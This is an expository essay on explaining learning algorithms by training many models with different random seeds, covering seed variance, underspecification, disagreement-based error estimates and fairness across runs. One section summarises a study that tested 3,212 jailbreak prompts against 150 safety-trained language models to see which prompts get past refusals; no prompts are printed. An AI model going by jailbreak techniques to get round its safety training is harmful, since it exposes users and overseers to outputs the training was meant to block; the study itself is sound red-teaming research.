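# Explaining learning algorithms through sampled populations of trained models

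## What is explained when one explains a learning algorithm and not a model?

A machine-learning model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A program, rather than a person, sets the weights through a training method called gradient descent. The program gives them random starting values, runs the model on a small batch of training examples, measures how wrong the answers are (the loss), and works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It makes all these changes at once, then repeats the process with the next batch, thousands or millions of times over. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a neural network learns, not what it learns.

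Most research on what a network has learned analyzes one trained model. A smaller body of work starts from the fact that running the same program twice on the same data gives two different models, which may agree on nearly every ordinary input but differ on unusual ones. A claim that a certain way of training leads to a certain behaviour is therefore about all the models that training could produce, and any one model is a single draw from them. To support such a claim, researchers train many models and study across this sample what the models do, how they work inside, and which training examples they depend on.

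### A random map from data to models

A learning algorithm is everything that turns training data into a model except the data and the random numbers. It takes in the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the loss, the settings and the schedule. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write it as a function A with two inputs, a data set S and a random seed:

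f = A(S; seed)

The trained model is the output f. A run is one complete execution, and a recipe is A with one fixed S.

"Seed" is shorthand for several sources of chance, which Summers and Dinneen (2021) go through one by one in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. Many recipes also flip or crop each training image at random to vary the data, and many use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The hardware adds further variation, because the software libraries that do the arithmetic on graphics processors often give up exact repeatability for speed. In one test, a single operation varied by 0.003%.

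That last source is small, but it determines whether the formula is literally true. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that fixing three seeds (for starting weights, data order and image alterations) gives the same network every time. But *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that on graphics processors, with everything else fixed, the weights of repeated runs drifted apart within 100 steps, while on ordinary processors the runs matched exactly even after 10,000. Tiny differences grow during training, and when Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the final models varied nearly as much as they do from all the other sources together. So either the engineers force the hardware to be repeatable, which makes training somewhat slower, or "seed" has to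 include whatever the hardware happened to do.

With a fresh seed for each run, f is a random variable, and it has a distribution. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define this model distribution, for a given data set S, as the probability that training ends in any given set B of possible weights:

μ(B) = Pr[A(S; seed) ∈ B]

Nobody can write out μ for a real network, but we can sample from it. Each training run is one draw, and a finite collection of draws is a population. We can also measure something about every model, such as its accuracy or its answer to a particular question, and study how that measurement is distributed. This is much easier than working with a distribution over millions of weights.

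### Good model or good algorithm?

Luo and Barber complain that researchers slide from one claim to another. A paper may state that logistic regression performs well on some problem, and then back this up by testing the one model that logistic regression produced from one data set. They separate four questions, all about performance on data from some source P:

- EvaluateModel: how well does the fitted model f perform?
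- EvaluateAlg: how well does the algorithm A perform?
- CompareModel: which of two fitted models performs better?
- CompareAlg: which of two algorithms performs better?

The difference lies in what one averages over. Let ℓ(f(X), Y) be the loss of model f on a test input X whose right answer is Y. The model risk keeps f as it is and averages over test points from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The algorithm risk, for training sets of n examples, averages over the test point and also over a fresh draw of the training set S and a fresh seed:

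Rₙ(A) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f = A(S; seed)

The right-hand sides look alike, but in the second f is itself random. Averaging in two stages, first over test points and then over models, gives the identity that links them:

Rₙ(A) = E[R(f)]

Algorithm risk is the mean risk of the models an algorithm produces. A model with low R(f) may therefore be a lucky draw from a mediocre algorithm, and a good algorithm will sometimes produce a poor model. EvaluateAlg is also much harder to answer than EvaluateModel. A held-out test set is enough for EvaluateModel, but Luo and Barber prove that tests that only run the algorithm and assume nothing about it cannot answer EvaluateAlg unless data are plentiful.

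Dietterich (1998) drew this distinction in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which listed nine statistical questions in machine learning and divided most of them by whether they concern classifiers or algorithms. For example, a company that sells an instrument with a trained blood-cell classifier built in needs to evaluate that classifier. A company whose e-mail program learns to filter each user's junk mail needs to evaluate the algorithm, because it will build a different filter for each user. Dietterich noted that a sound test of algorithms must account for several sources of variation, including internal randomness such as a neural network's random starting weights. He proposed handling this randomness by running the algorithm several times.

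Sometimes the distinction between an algorithm and a fitted model matters little for risk. Suppose that deleting any one of the n training examples changes the loss on a fresh test point by no more than β on average. Luo and Barber show that for an algorithm without internal randomness, the gap between the model's risk R(f) and the algorithm's risk Rₙ(A) is then at most 2nβ on average. If β shrinks faster than 1/n, one fitted model is therefore enough to estimate the algorithm's risk. Luo and Barber note that even fairly simple algorithms often vary too much to meet this condition. With 50,000 training examples, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 only if β is below one ten-millionth. Even when the condition is met, two models with the same risk can differ in nearly everything else one might want explained.

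An average over trained models also depends on what varies between training runs. Luo and Barber redraw the training data. So does *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), a paper on comparing algorithms, whose "induced model class" is the distribution of models obtained by applying an algorithm to randomly sampled data sets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary only the starting weights and the batches. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) does the same when it defines the quantity to predict as the expected output, over training randomness, for a given subset of the data.

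A claim about a population of trained models is about an algorithm on a kind of problem if the data are redrawn for each run, and about a recipe, meaning the algorithm together with a particular data set, if the data are fixed. Suppose that every photograph of a horse in a data set happens to carry a watermark. Every run may come to depend on the watermark, which would be a true and important fact about the recipe but false of the same algorithm on horse photographs in general. Averaging the model risk over seeds gives the risk of the recipe, and averaging that over data sets gives the algorithm risk. Researchers cannot redraw the internet data used to train large language models, so claims about these models are nearly always about a recipe at best.

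Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for a science of training, point out that studying a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. That is a choice, and another researcher may reasonably want those details explained. Even data order can be treated either as noise or as something to explain. Examples that arrive late in training have more influence on the model, so researchers who reshuffle the data and retrain are answering a different question from those who study how each example affected a particular model, given the order in which the examples were seen.

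### Tomatoes and cucumbers

Suppose a recipe trains a network to tell tomatoes from cucumbers. In the training photographs, every tomato is red and round and every cucumber is green and long, so either colour or shape is enough to distinguish them. A researcher runs the recipe 100 times with different random seeds. All 100 models score 99% on new photographs from the same source, which is an in-distribution test. She then runs an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs from a different source, in this case photographs of unripe tomatoes that are green but round. Seventy models call nearly all of them cucumbers because they rely on colour, while the other thirty rely on shape and get nearly all of them right. Researchers use the term underspecification for this situation, in which models score the same on the usual test but have learned different rules.

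| Statement | One of the 70 colour models | The recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 99% on ordinary photographs | True | True of all 100 runs |
| Classifies by colour | True | False: 30 runs did not |
| Yields a colour model in about 70% of runs | Does not apply | True, as an estimate |
| Gives colour 70% of the weight and shape 30% | False | False |
| Gets about 30% of unripe tomatoes right | False: almost none | True of the mean, false of every model |

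The fourth statement is true of neither, because it describes a split between models as a mixture inside each model, and no model here uses a mixture. The last is more misleading because its arithmetic is right. Thirty per cent is the expected accuracy on unripe tomatoes, as given by the identity above, but no run produced a model that behaves that way, because the outcomes fall into separate groups and the mean describes none of them.

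Suppose the researcher had trained only one model, examined it carefully and reported that "networks trained this way use colour". She would have had a 70% chance of reaching that conclusion and a 30% chance of reaching the opposite one. Either conclusion would have been true of her model but false of the training recipe, which produces both kinds of model.

### Three things that go by the name of explanation

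If someone asks for an explanation of the recipe, the 70–30 split is one possible answer. It describes the model distribution, so the researcher knows what to expect of run 101, but it doesn't explain what the split depends on.

To give a causal account of how the distribution of trained models depends on the training recipe, she has to change the recipe. She might add two hundred unripe tomatoes to the training set or halve the learning rate, then retrain a hundred times and find that only five models now rely on colour. The framework of Mlodozeniec and colleagues gives this kind of account by comparing the distribution of outcomes before and after chosen training examples are removed. They note that removing an example can change the spread of outcomes considerably while barely changing the mean. A causal account can establish that a change has an effect without explaining how, just as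 a drug trial can establish that a pill lowers blood pressure without identifying the mechanism.

The how is an account of the way training produces the distribution. In the invented case, perhaps a few small changes to the weights are enough to pick out colour. Colour would then lower the loss early on and leave little error from which the network could learn shape, except in runs whose starting weights happened to favour edges. This account would have to explain why the split is 70–30 and not 95–5, and it would have to hold up when tested by an experiment in the middle of training. Biderman and colleagues cite a real experiment of this kind. Language models of a certain type rather suddenly developed an internal structure that tracks syntax, and their grammar improved soon afterwards. Researchers manipulated the timing of the first event and confirmed that it caused the second.

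Biderman and colleagues want a science of AI to provide this account of training. They would ask why a model developed a behaviour at all, instead of why it did X on input Y. To measure progress, they propose three abilities of rising difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, intervening while a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. They caution that these abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it. One can predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a procedure by trying settings until something works, without understanding why it works.

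Some critics object that neural networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any real theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and succeed by using statistics. That seems fair in principle, but their main example is predicting a language model's loss from its size and the amount of compute used to train it, and they concede that extending this to capabilities, biases and safety is still a challenge. Predicting whether a network will rely on colour or shape is one of these harder problems.

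### The model in use and the process behind it

The argument for studying one model closely is that people use one model. A widely deployed language model, like the blood-cell instrument, serves everybody with a single set of weights. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computation inside a network), expressed this view in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He saw the core of the field as taking a single checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, and understanding it, even if this takes a lot of work. He cared more about finding out whether a specific system is doing good or bad things than about the general science of deep learning, which he thought might be harmful on balance. In the invented example, a shop about to install one of the hundred networks would learn more from spending an afternoon testing that network on unripe tomatoes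 than from the 70–30 split.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, reach a similar position from the study of data attribution, which predicts how a model's output would change if its training data were different. Let f̂ be a prediction made from the data alone and f the output that a run actually gives. Then the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink the first term, but no method that looks only at the data can reduce the second, which is the variance between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom conclude that such methods explain learning algorithms and not individual models. They instead fix the starting weights and the data order, which makes the variance zero, and ask how this specific model would have turned out with different data. They add that someone interested in the algorithm can repeat this over many seeds and average the results,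 so the two kinds of explanation are connected.

A finding about a single model may not hold for other models trained by the same algorithm. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined VPT, a network that plays the video game Minecraft. They found that when a villager in brown clothes stands still under green leaves, the agent mistakes him for a tree trunk and, in roughly 30% of episodes, punches him to death. They described themselves as "like a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and wrote that agents retrained with other seeds might well have treated the villager differently. The 30% figure comes from one set of weights that chooses its actions partly by chance, so running more episodes with VPT would not show how much agents vary from one training run to another. The thirty shape models in the tomato example do provide evidence about the population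 of models that the algorithm produces.

A larger sample would not satisfy everybody either. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the position paper with Biderman, argues that researchers should study how models develop during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the study of finished models to anatomy and the study of training to embryology, but Saphra prefers a comparison to evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once thought a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in its nest, an explanation that failed once people considered how the cuckoo's habits evolved. It is easy to invent similar stories about finished networks. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of image classifiers in which single neurons respond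 strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though they look essential. Biderman and colleagues describe them as a remnant of early training. In his own interview, Nanda had said he expected such remnants to exist but knew of no concrete case.

Saphra's essay includes a warning for people who work with populations, too. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with many seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters, which behaved differently on new kinds of input. The finished models were equally consistent with two explanations. The runs might have ended up in different places for good, or one cluster might have held slower runs that would join the other with more training. No number of finished models could have settled the question, so it took checkpoints saved during training. These showed that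 models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it with time, while some others crossed over to the better one.

She does not claim that training history answers every question. She writes that causal claims still need interventions, and that researchers can read some simple facts off a finished model, such as which neurons respond to which property. She also sees the variation between runs as useful. If an internal structure and a behaviour are correlated across many random starts, with everything else controlled, the link between them is much more credible than one observed in a single network. Even a researcher who cares about only one of the hundred tomato networks can use the other ninety-nine this way. If the researcher believes that a certain group of neurons makes that network rely on colour, they can check whether a similar group appears in the other colour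 networks and is missing from the thirty that rely on shape.

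## How much do models from the same recipe differ in what they do?

The tomato example assumed that a hundred runs of one recipe could score the same on an ordinary test but differently on an unusual one. Real populations behave much like that, except that their scores on ordinary tests are never exactly the same, and the small differences take some care to interpret.

### Do lucky seeds exist?

Keller Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 240,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks with each of four recipes, which differed only in the number of passes (epochs) through the training data.

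| Passes through the training data | Best run minus worst run | Standard deviation of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 13.2 points | 1.87 points |
| 4 | 6.6 points | 0.56 points |
| 16 | 1.7 points | 0.19 points |
| 64 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |

After 64 passes, the average network scored 94.42%, but some seeds produced networks that scored above 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than the average network. That looks like a real gain, because less than one point has separated the two best published methods for most of CIFAR-10's history.

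Jordan tested whether some seeds give better networks by dividing the test images into two halves of 5,000 and comparing each network's scores on them. After short training, networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 passes through the training data this was hardly true. The top quarter of networks on the first half then beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training many networks and keeping the best scorer therefore mostly fits the seed to the test images.

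Jordan then asked whether chance on single images could account for the whole spread. Let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that get test image i wrong, and suppose that a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on others. Each image is then a biased coin that every run flips afresh, and a run's test error is the average of n flips, with variance

Var = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image adds the most to this sum when half the runs get it wrong, and nothing when every run gets it right. For the 64-pass recipe, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The independence assumption also closely matches the results for pairs of images. In one pair of hard images, 36.2% of networks got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of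 test images departed from independence by more than two points.

After a tiny correction, the small excess of observed over predicted variance is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The corresponding standard deviation is only 0.033 points for the 64-pass recipe. It was 0.034 points for 1,000 larger networks that Jordan trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. For the 4-pass recipe it was 0.52 points, so seeds matter when training stops early. When training runs to completion, the model risk R(f) on familiar data is nearly the same for every run of these recipes, so a single run is enough to estimate it.

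### Equal scores, different answers

Two models with the same test score can make mistakes on different inputs. If two networks each get 560 of 10,000 images wrong, they might fail on the same 560 and could agree on every image, or they might fail on entirely different ones and disagree on 1,120. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore measures how seeds affect both the variance of language models' overall scores and the consistency of their answers to individual inputs.

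In a Microsoft Research blog post, ten networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, averaged 81.51% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Averaging the outputs of all ten raised accuracy to about 84.7%, which would be impossible if they had all learned the same function. The post's explanation is that most images contain several features that could each identify the class. Most photographs of a car, for example, show its wheels, headlights and windows. A network quickly learns some of these features, and which ones it learns depends on the seed. Little error then remains from which to learn the others, and the network memorizes the few images it still gets wrong. A network that relies on wheels may therefore misclassify a car photographed from the front, while one that relies on headlights classifies it correctly. If the photographs that are hard for each network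 are about equally common, the two will get similar scores.

The researchers proved this for data with such a structure. They also found that averaging did not help on several kinds of artificial data without it, which supports the explanation but doesn't establish that real photographs have this structure.

### Estimating error without labels

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds and counted how often the two gave different answers on new images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate. In one population, which differed only in starting weights, the networks got 33.7% of test images wrong on average and pairs disagreed on 30.7%, although the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so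 this method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over runs, if the population is calibrated. In a calibrated population, 30% of the images that 30% of runs call a cat really are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and class.

The proof is short for two classes, say cats and dogs. It starts with the images that a fraction q of runs classify as cats.

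- Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a fraction q of the images are cats, and a random run gets these wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are dogs, which it gets wrong with probability q. The error rate is again 2q(1 − q).

In effect, the right answer in a calibrated population is distributed like the answer of one more run.

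Jordan used the same condition to explain why test scores vary between runs. In the two-class case, the prediction for each image has variance q(1 − q), which is half the error rate just derived. If errors are independent across images, the variance of the test score is then about err/(2n), where err is the recipe's mean error rate and n is the number of test images. A recipe with 5% error and 10,000 test images should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs. Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

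The estimate depends on calibration holding on the same data, and checking that requires labels, a weakness Jiang and colleagues acknowledged. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular, since anyone who has the labels might as well measure the error directly. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, so the guarantee is weakest when a warning would be most useful. This happened even on the ordinary test set, and calibration was worse still on a test set that mixed in images from another source.

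The method sometimes works without the guarantee. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other kinds. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held roughly in all but three pairings, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examined two unfamiliar test sets on which calibration clearly failed. Agreement still ranked performance well on both, with rank correlations of 0.926 and, on the set with worse calibration, 0.979. Disagreement may therefore show which of several models is better even when it misestimates their error.

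### A hundred BERTs

This method cannot detect mistakes that all runs share, and a well-known population of language models had many of them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one copy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) 100 separate times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. The task, from a data set called MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

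All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. Two models disagreed on 6.9% of the examples on average, less than half their error rate of about 16%. All the models got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, about a third of a typical model's errors. Some of those examples arguably had the wrong label.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a model can often succeed by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. That rule fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples of this kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Their mean accuracy was 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These results could not have been predicted from the models' MNLI scores.

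However, the variation was concentrated in one of six broad categories. Even within that category, the models barely differed when the first sentence was in the passive voice. For example, "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no model got more than 4% of such examples right. So a hundred models from the same recipe can all fail an unfamiliar test in the same way.

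McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many low points that training could equally well reach, so small random differences decide where a run ends up. As remedies, they proposed models with stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also conjectured that the models would have varied even more if BERT's pretraining had differed between runs.

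### Underspecification in practice

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that underspecification is a general problem. It distinguishes this problem from failures in which the training data reward the wrong rule. Surgeons, for instance, often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so a network trained on such photographs gains accuracy by looking for ink. Any accurate model would learn to do this, and all would fail on unmarked skin. When a recipe is underspecified, a model could learn a better rule without losing test accuracy, but nothing in the recipe favours that rule. The sign of underspecification is that identically trained models differ from each other on a new kind of data, even if they all do worse on it.

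They retrained a model with different seeds, confirmed that the copies scored similarly on an ordinary test, and then applied "stress tests" chosen for the application. They looked at how large the variation was, whether ordinary scores predicted it, and whether it reflected systematic differences between models. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same pretraining on 300 million images.

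| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

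Jordan's later analysis can be used to check whether these spreads are larger than chance would produce. Independent errors on n images can produce a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.22 points for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's test set. The 2.4 points on pixelated images are more than ten times that. The figures for brightness and ObjectNet are much closer to what chance could produce, though D'Amour and colleagues tested ObjectNet separately and found more variation than random errors would explain. Jordan's own 1,000 ImageNet networks show the same pattern after the noise is removed, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

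Disagreement was a poor guide to error here too. Pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images, but the models' error rate was 24.1%. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 13.8%. The networks behind Jiang and colleagues' main result had fitted their training data almost perfectly, which may be one reason that result was different. Another may be that the BiT copies, like the hundred BERTs, started from the same pretrained weights and so inherited the same mistakes.

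D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while results on HANS and similar tests depended on the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned the five copies to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy on the similarity task was a poor predictor of its correlation. The recipe could produce an accurate model without a strong stereotype, but did not do so reliably.

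The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and sampling noise was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary in accuracy on two skin types, but noise could easily account for the variation on one, and D'Amour and colleagues called the evidence for the other exploratory.

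### Six seeds of a speech recognizer

The same pattern appears in newer, larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech recognizer built on a language model with two billion weights, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. They trained six models from identical starting weights, each with a different seed. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the models' word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words they got wrong) differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest. For a version with eight billion weights, trained with three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

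Common Voice is also harder, and a higher error rate leaves more room for variation. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided each standard deviation by the mean error rate. The ratio was 1.1% for LibriSpeech, 4.7% for a harder portion of LibriSpeech and 18.6% for Common Voice, so difficulty accounts for part of the rise but not most of it. Too few test recordings did not cause the variation either. When they enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds barely changed.

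Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied fairness, which researchers usually measure on a single trained model. The error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, spanned 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the error bar normally reported for one run was 1.76 points wide. They also varied how strongly the system compresses audio. In a balanced comparison, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8.3%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about nine tenths of the variation. If two systems are each trained only once, a difference between their ethnic gaps could easily be due to the seeds.

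### Where the training data reach

These populations support the claim that training data determine how a model behaves on inputs like those in the data, but not on other inputs. Gradient descent corrects any run that does badly on common kinds of input. Two runs that differ only on inputs unlike anything in the data have the same training loss, so nothing in training makes them agree on those inputs.

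Text from the same source as the training data can still contain many words that the training data rarely cover, and models trained with different seeds can differ on those words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models with 14 to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size and test text from the same source as the training text. Models from different seeds ended up close on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but further apart on rare words than they had been before training. Larger models came closer together, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. All of these models are much smaller than today's, so how far the trend continues is an open question.

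The variation between seeds seems to depend more on the variety of the training data than on its amount. When Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. But increasing the data from 100 to 460 hours with the same kind of clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds. A direct test that changed the variety and held the amount fixed gave a result in the same direction, but with six seeds it was inconclusive.

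Where the training data allow several behaviours, runs sometimes fall into distinct clusters instead of spreading out evenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that were trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that did well and one that did not, much like the colour and shape networks in the tomato example.

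Some populations vary widely even on familiar tests. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger one, whose test scores could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Fine-tuning the larger model is known to be unstable, and earlier researchers had suggested that a gentler, longer training schedule would help. This resembles the case of the CIFAR-10 networks whose training stopped after four passes. The claim that data determine a model's behaviour can hold only if training reliably gets the model to fit the data.

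*Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports a recent exception that is harder to explain this way. Three runs of a model that answers questions about videos of musical performances scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%, although their final losses were nearly identical and the run with the lowest training loss had the lowest accuracy. Most of the variation came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. The proposed explanation is that a few answers had almost equal scores inside the model, so small differences determined which one it chose, but nobody has checked this. Three runs are a small sample, but they show that average loss can match across runs while accuracy on one type of question differs.

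Models from the same recipe vary most in certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which one can prove that no small alteration would change the model's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the results from ten seeds had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst were 83 points apart. By contrast, the ordinary accuracy of 50 ImageNet networks in an earlier study had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Unlike Jordan's lucky seeds, seeds that did well on one test set often did well on another, with a correlation of 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, so at least some of the differences are real. Even if the test inputs are ordinary, certification depends on the model's answers to every slightly altered version of them, and a finite training set can contain only a few of those.

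## What makes two runs part, and when is the outcome settled?

A language model goes through at least two stages of training, and each has its own randomness. The hundred BERTs shared one pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning, while most of the image classifiers differed from the first step. To find out how much each stage contributes to the differences between models, researchers pretrain several models on each of several data sets, then post-train each model several times. Some pairs of the resulting models share a pretraining run, some share only the pretraining data, and some share neither.

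### Data, pretraining run and post-training seed

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied this design to safety training. They started with 75 models from DataDecide, a public collection built to help developers choose training data. Each model has one billion weights, and the 75 cover 25 different pretraining text collections (corpora) with three seeds for each. The researchers gave every model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Part of this post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

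They then tested every model on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, and collected 20 responses to each prompt. A separate classifier judged whether each response was a refusal. Each model has a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one for each prompt, and the correlation between two profiles measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

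Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not have perfectly correlated profiles. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's responses into two halves and correlated the two profiles that resulted. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full profile is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b, whose observed correlation is r, is

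r / √(ρₐ ρ_b)

Suppose h is 0.90 for both models. Then ρ is about 0.95, and an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Corpus only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, more than five times as much as sharing a corpus did. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation for all 25 corpora. On one corpus, Chang and colleagues found a similar advantage for a shared run in models with 150 and 300 million weights, and also when they used different safety data. The corpora differ in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, but a more radical change of data might have a larger effect.

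Even models that share neither run nor corpus have similar profiles, because some prompts work on nearly every model and others on hardly any. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how effective each prompt's components were in general and subtract that from the profiles. This raised the advantage of a shared run on those prompts from 0.210 to 0.525. Using the full profiles, the researchers could also identify a model's twin from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases, and 50 random prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time.

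The classifier put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but an audit lowered this to 28%. If the classifier repeated its errors on twins' near-identical responses, it could inflate their correlation. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. The advantage of a shared run was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's, so classifier errors cannot explain most of the advantage.

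### How often a model fails

A correlation between profiles ignores their average level. Two models can find the same prompts hardest while one of them fails far more often, so Chang and colleagues analysed the average non-refusal rate separately. In a nested design, the rate y of one model is the sum of an overall mean m, a corpus effect c, a pretraining-run effect r and a post-training effect p:

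y = m + c + r + p

If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of y, and we can estimate each one's share. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Of the three, the corpus therefore matters most for how often a model fails, though it matters little for which prompts the model fails on. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the corpus.

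The other half of the variance makes it unreliable to compare data sets by training one model on each. A single model's rate estimated its corpus's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation between corpora (3.5 points). When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of corpora using one model from each, 23.4% of the rankings reversed the order given by all six models per corpus.

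Averaging three pretraining runs, each post-trained once, reduces the standard error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. Post-training one pretrained model three times would take much less compute but would help less, because all three copies share whatever was peculiar to that pretraining run. If the pretraining run and the post-training seed contribute to the variance in the ratio 32 to 19, the standard error would fall only to about 3.0 points.

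### Running the same seed again

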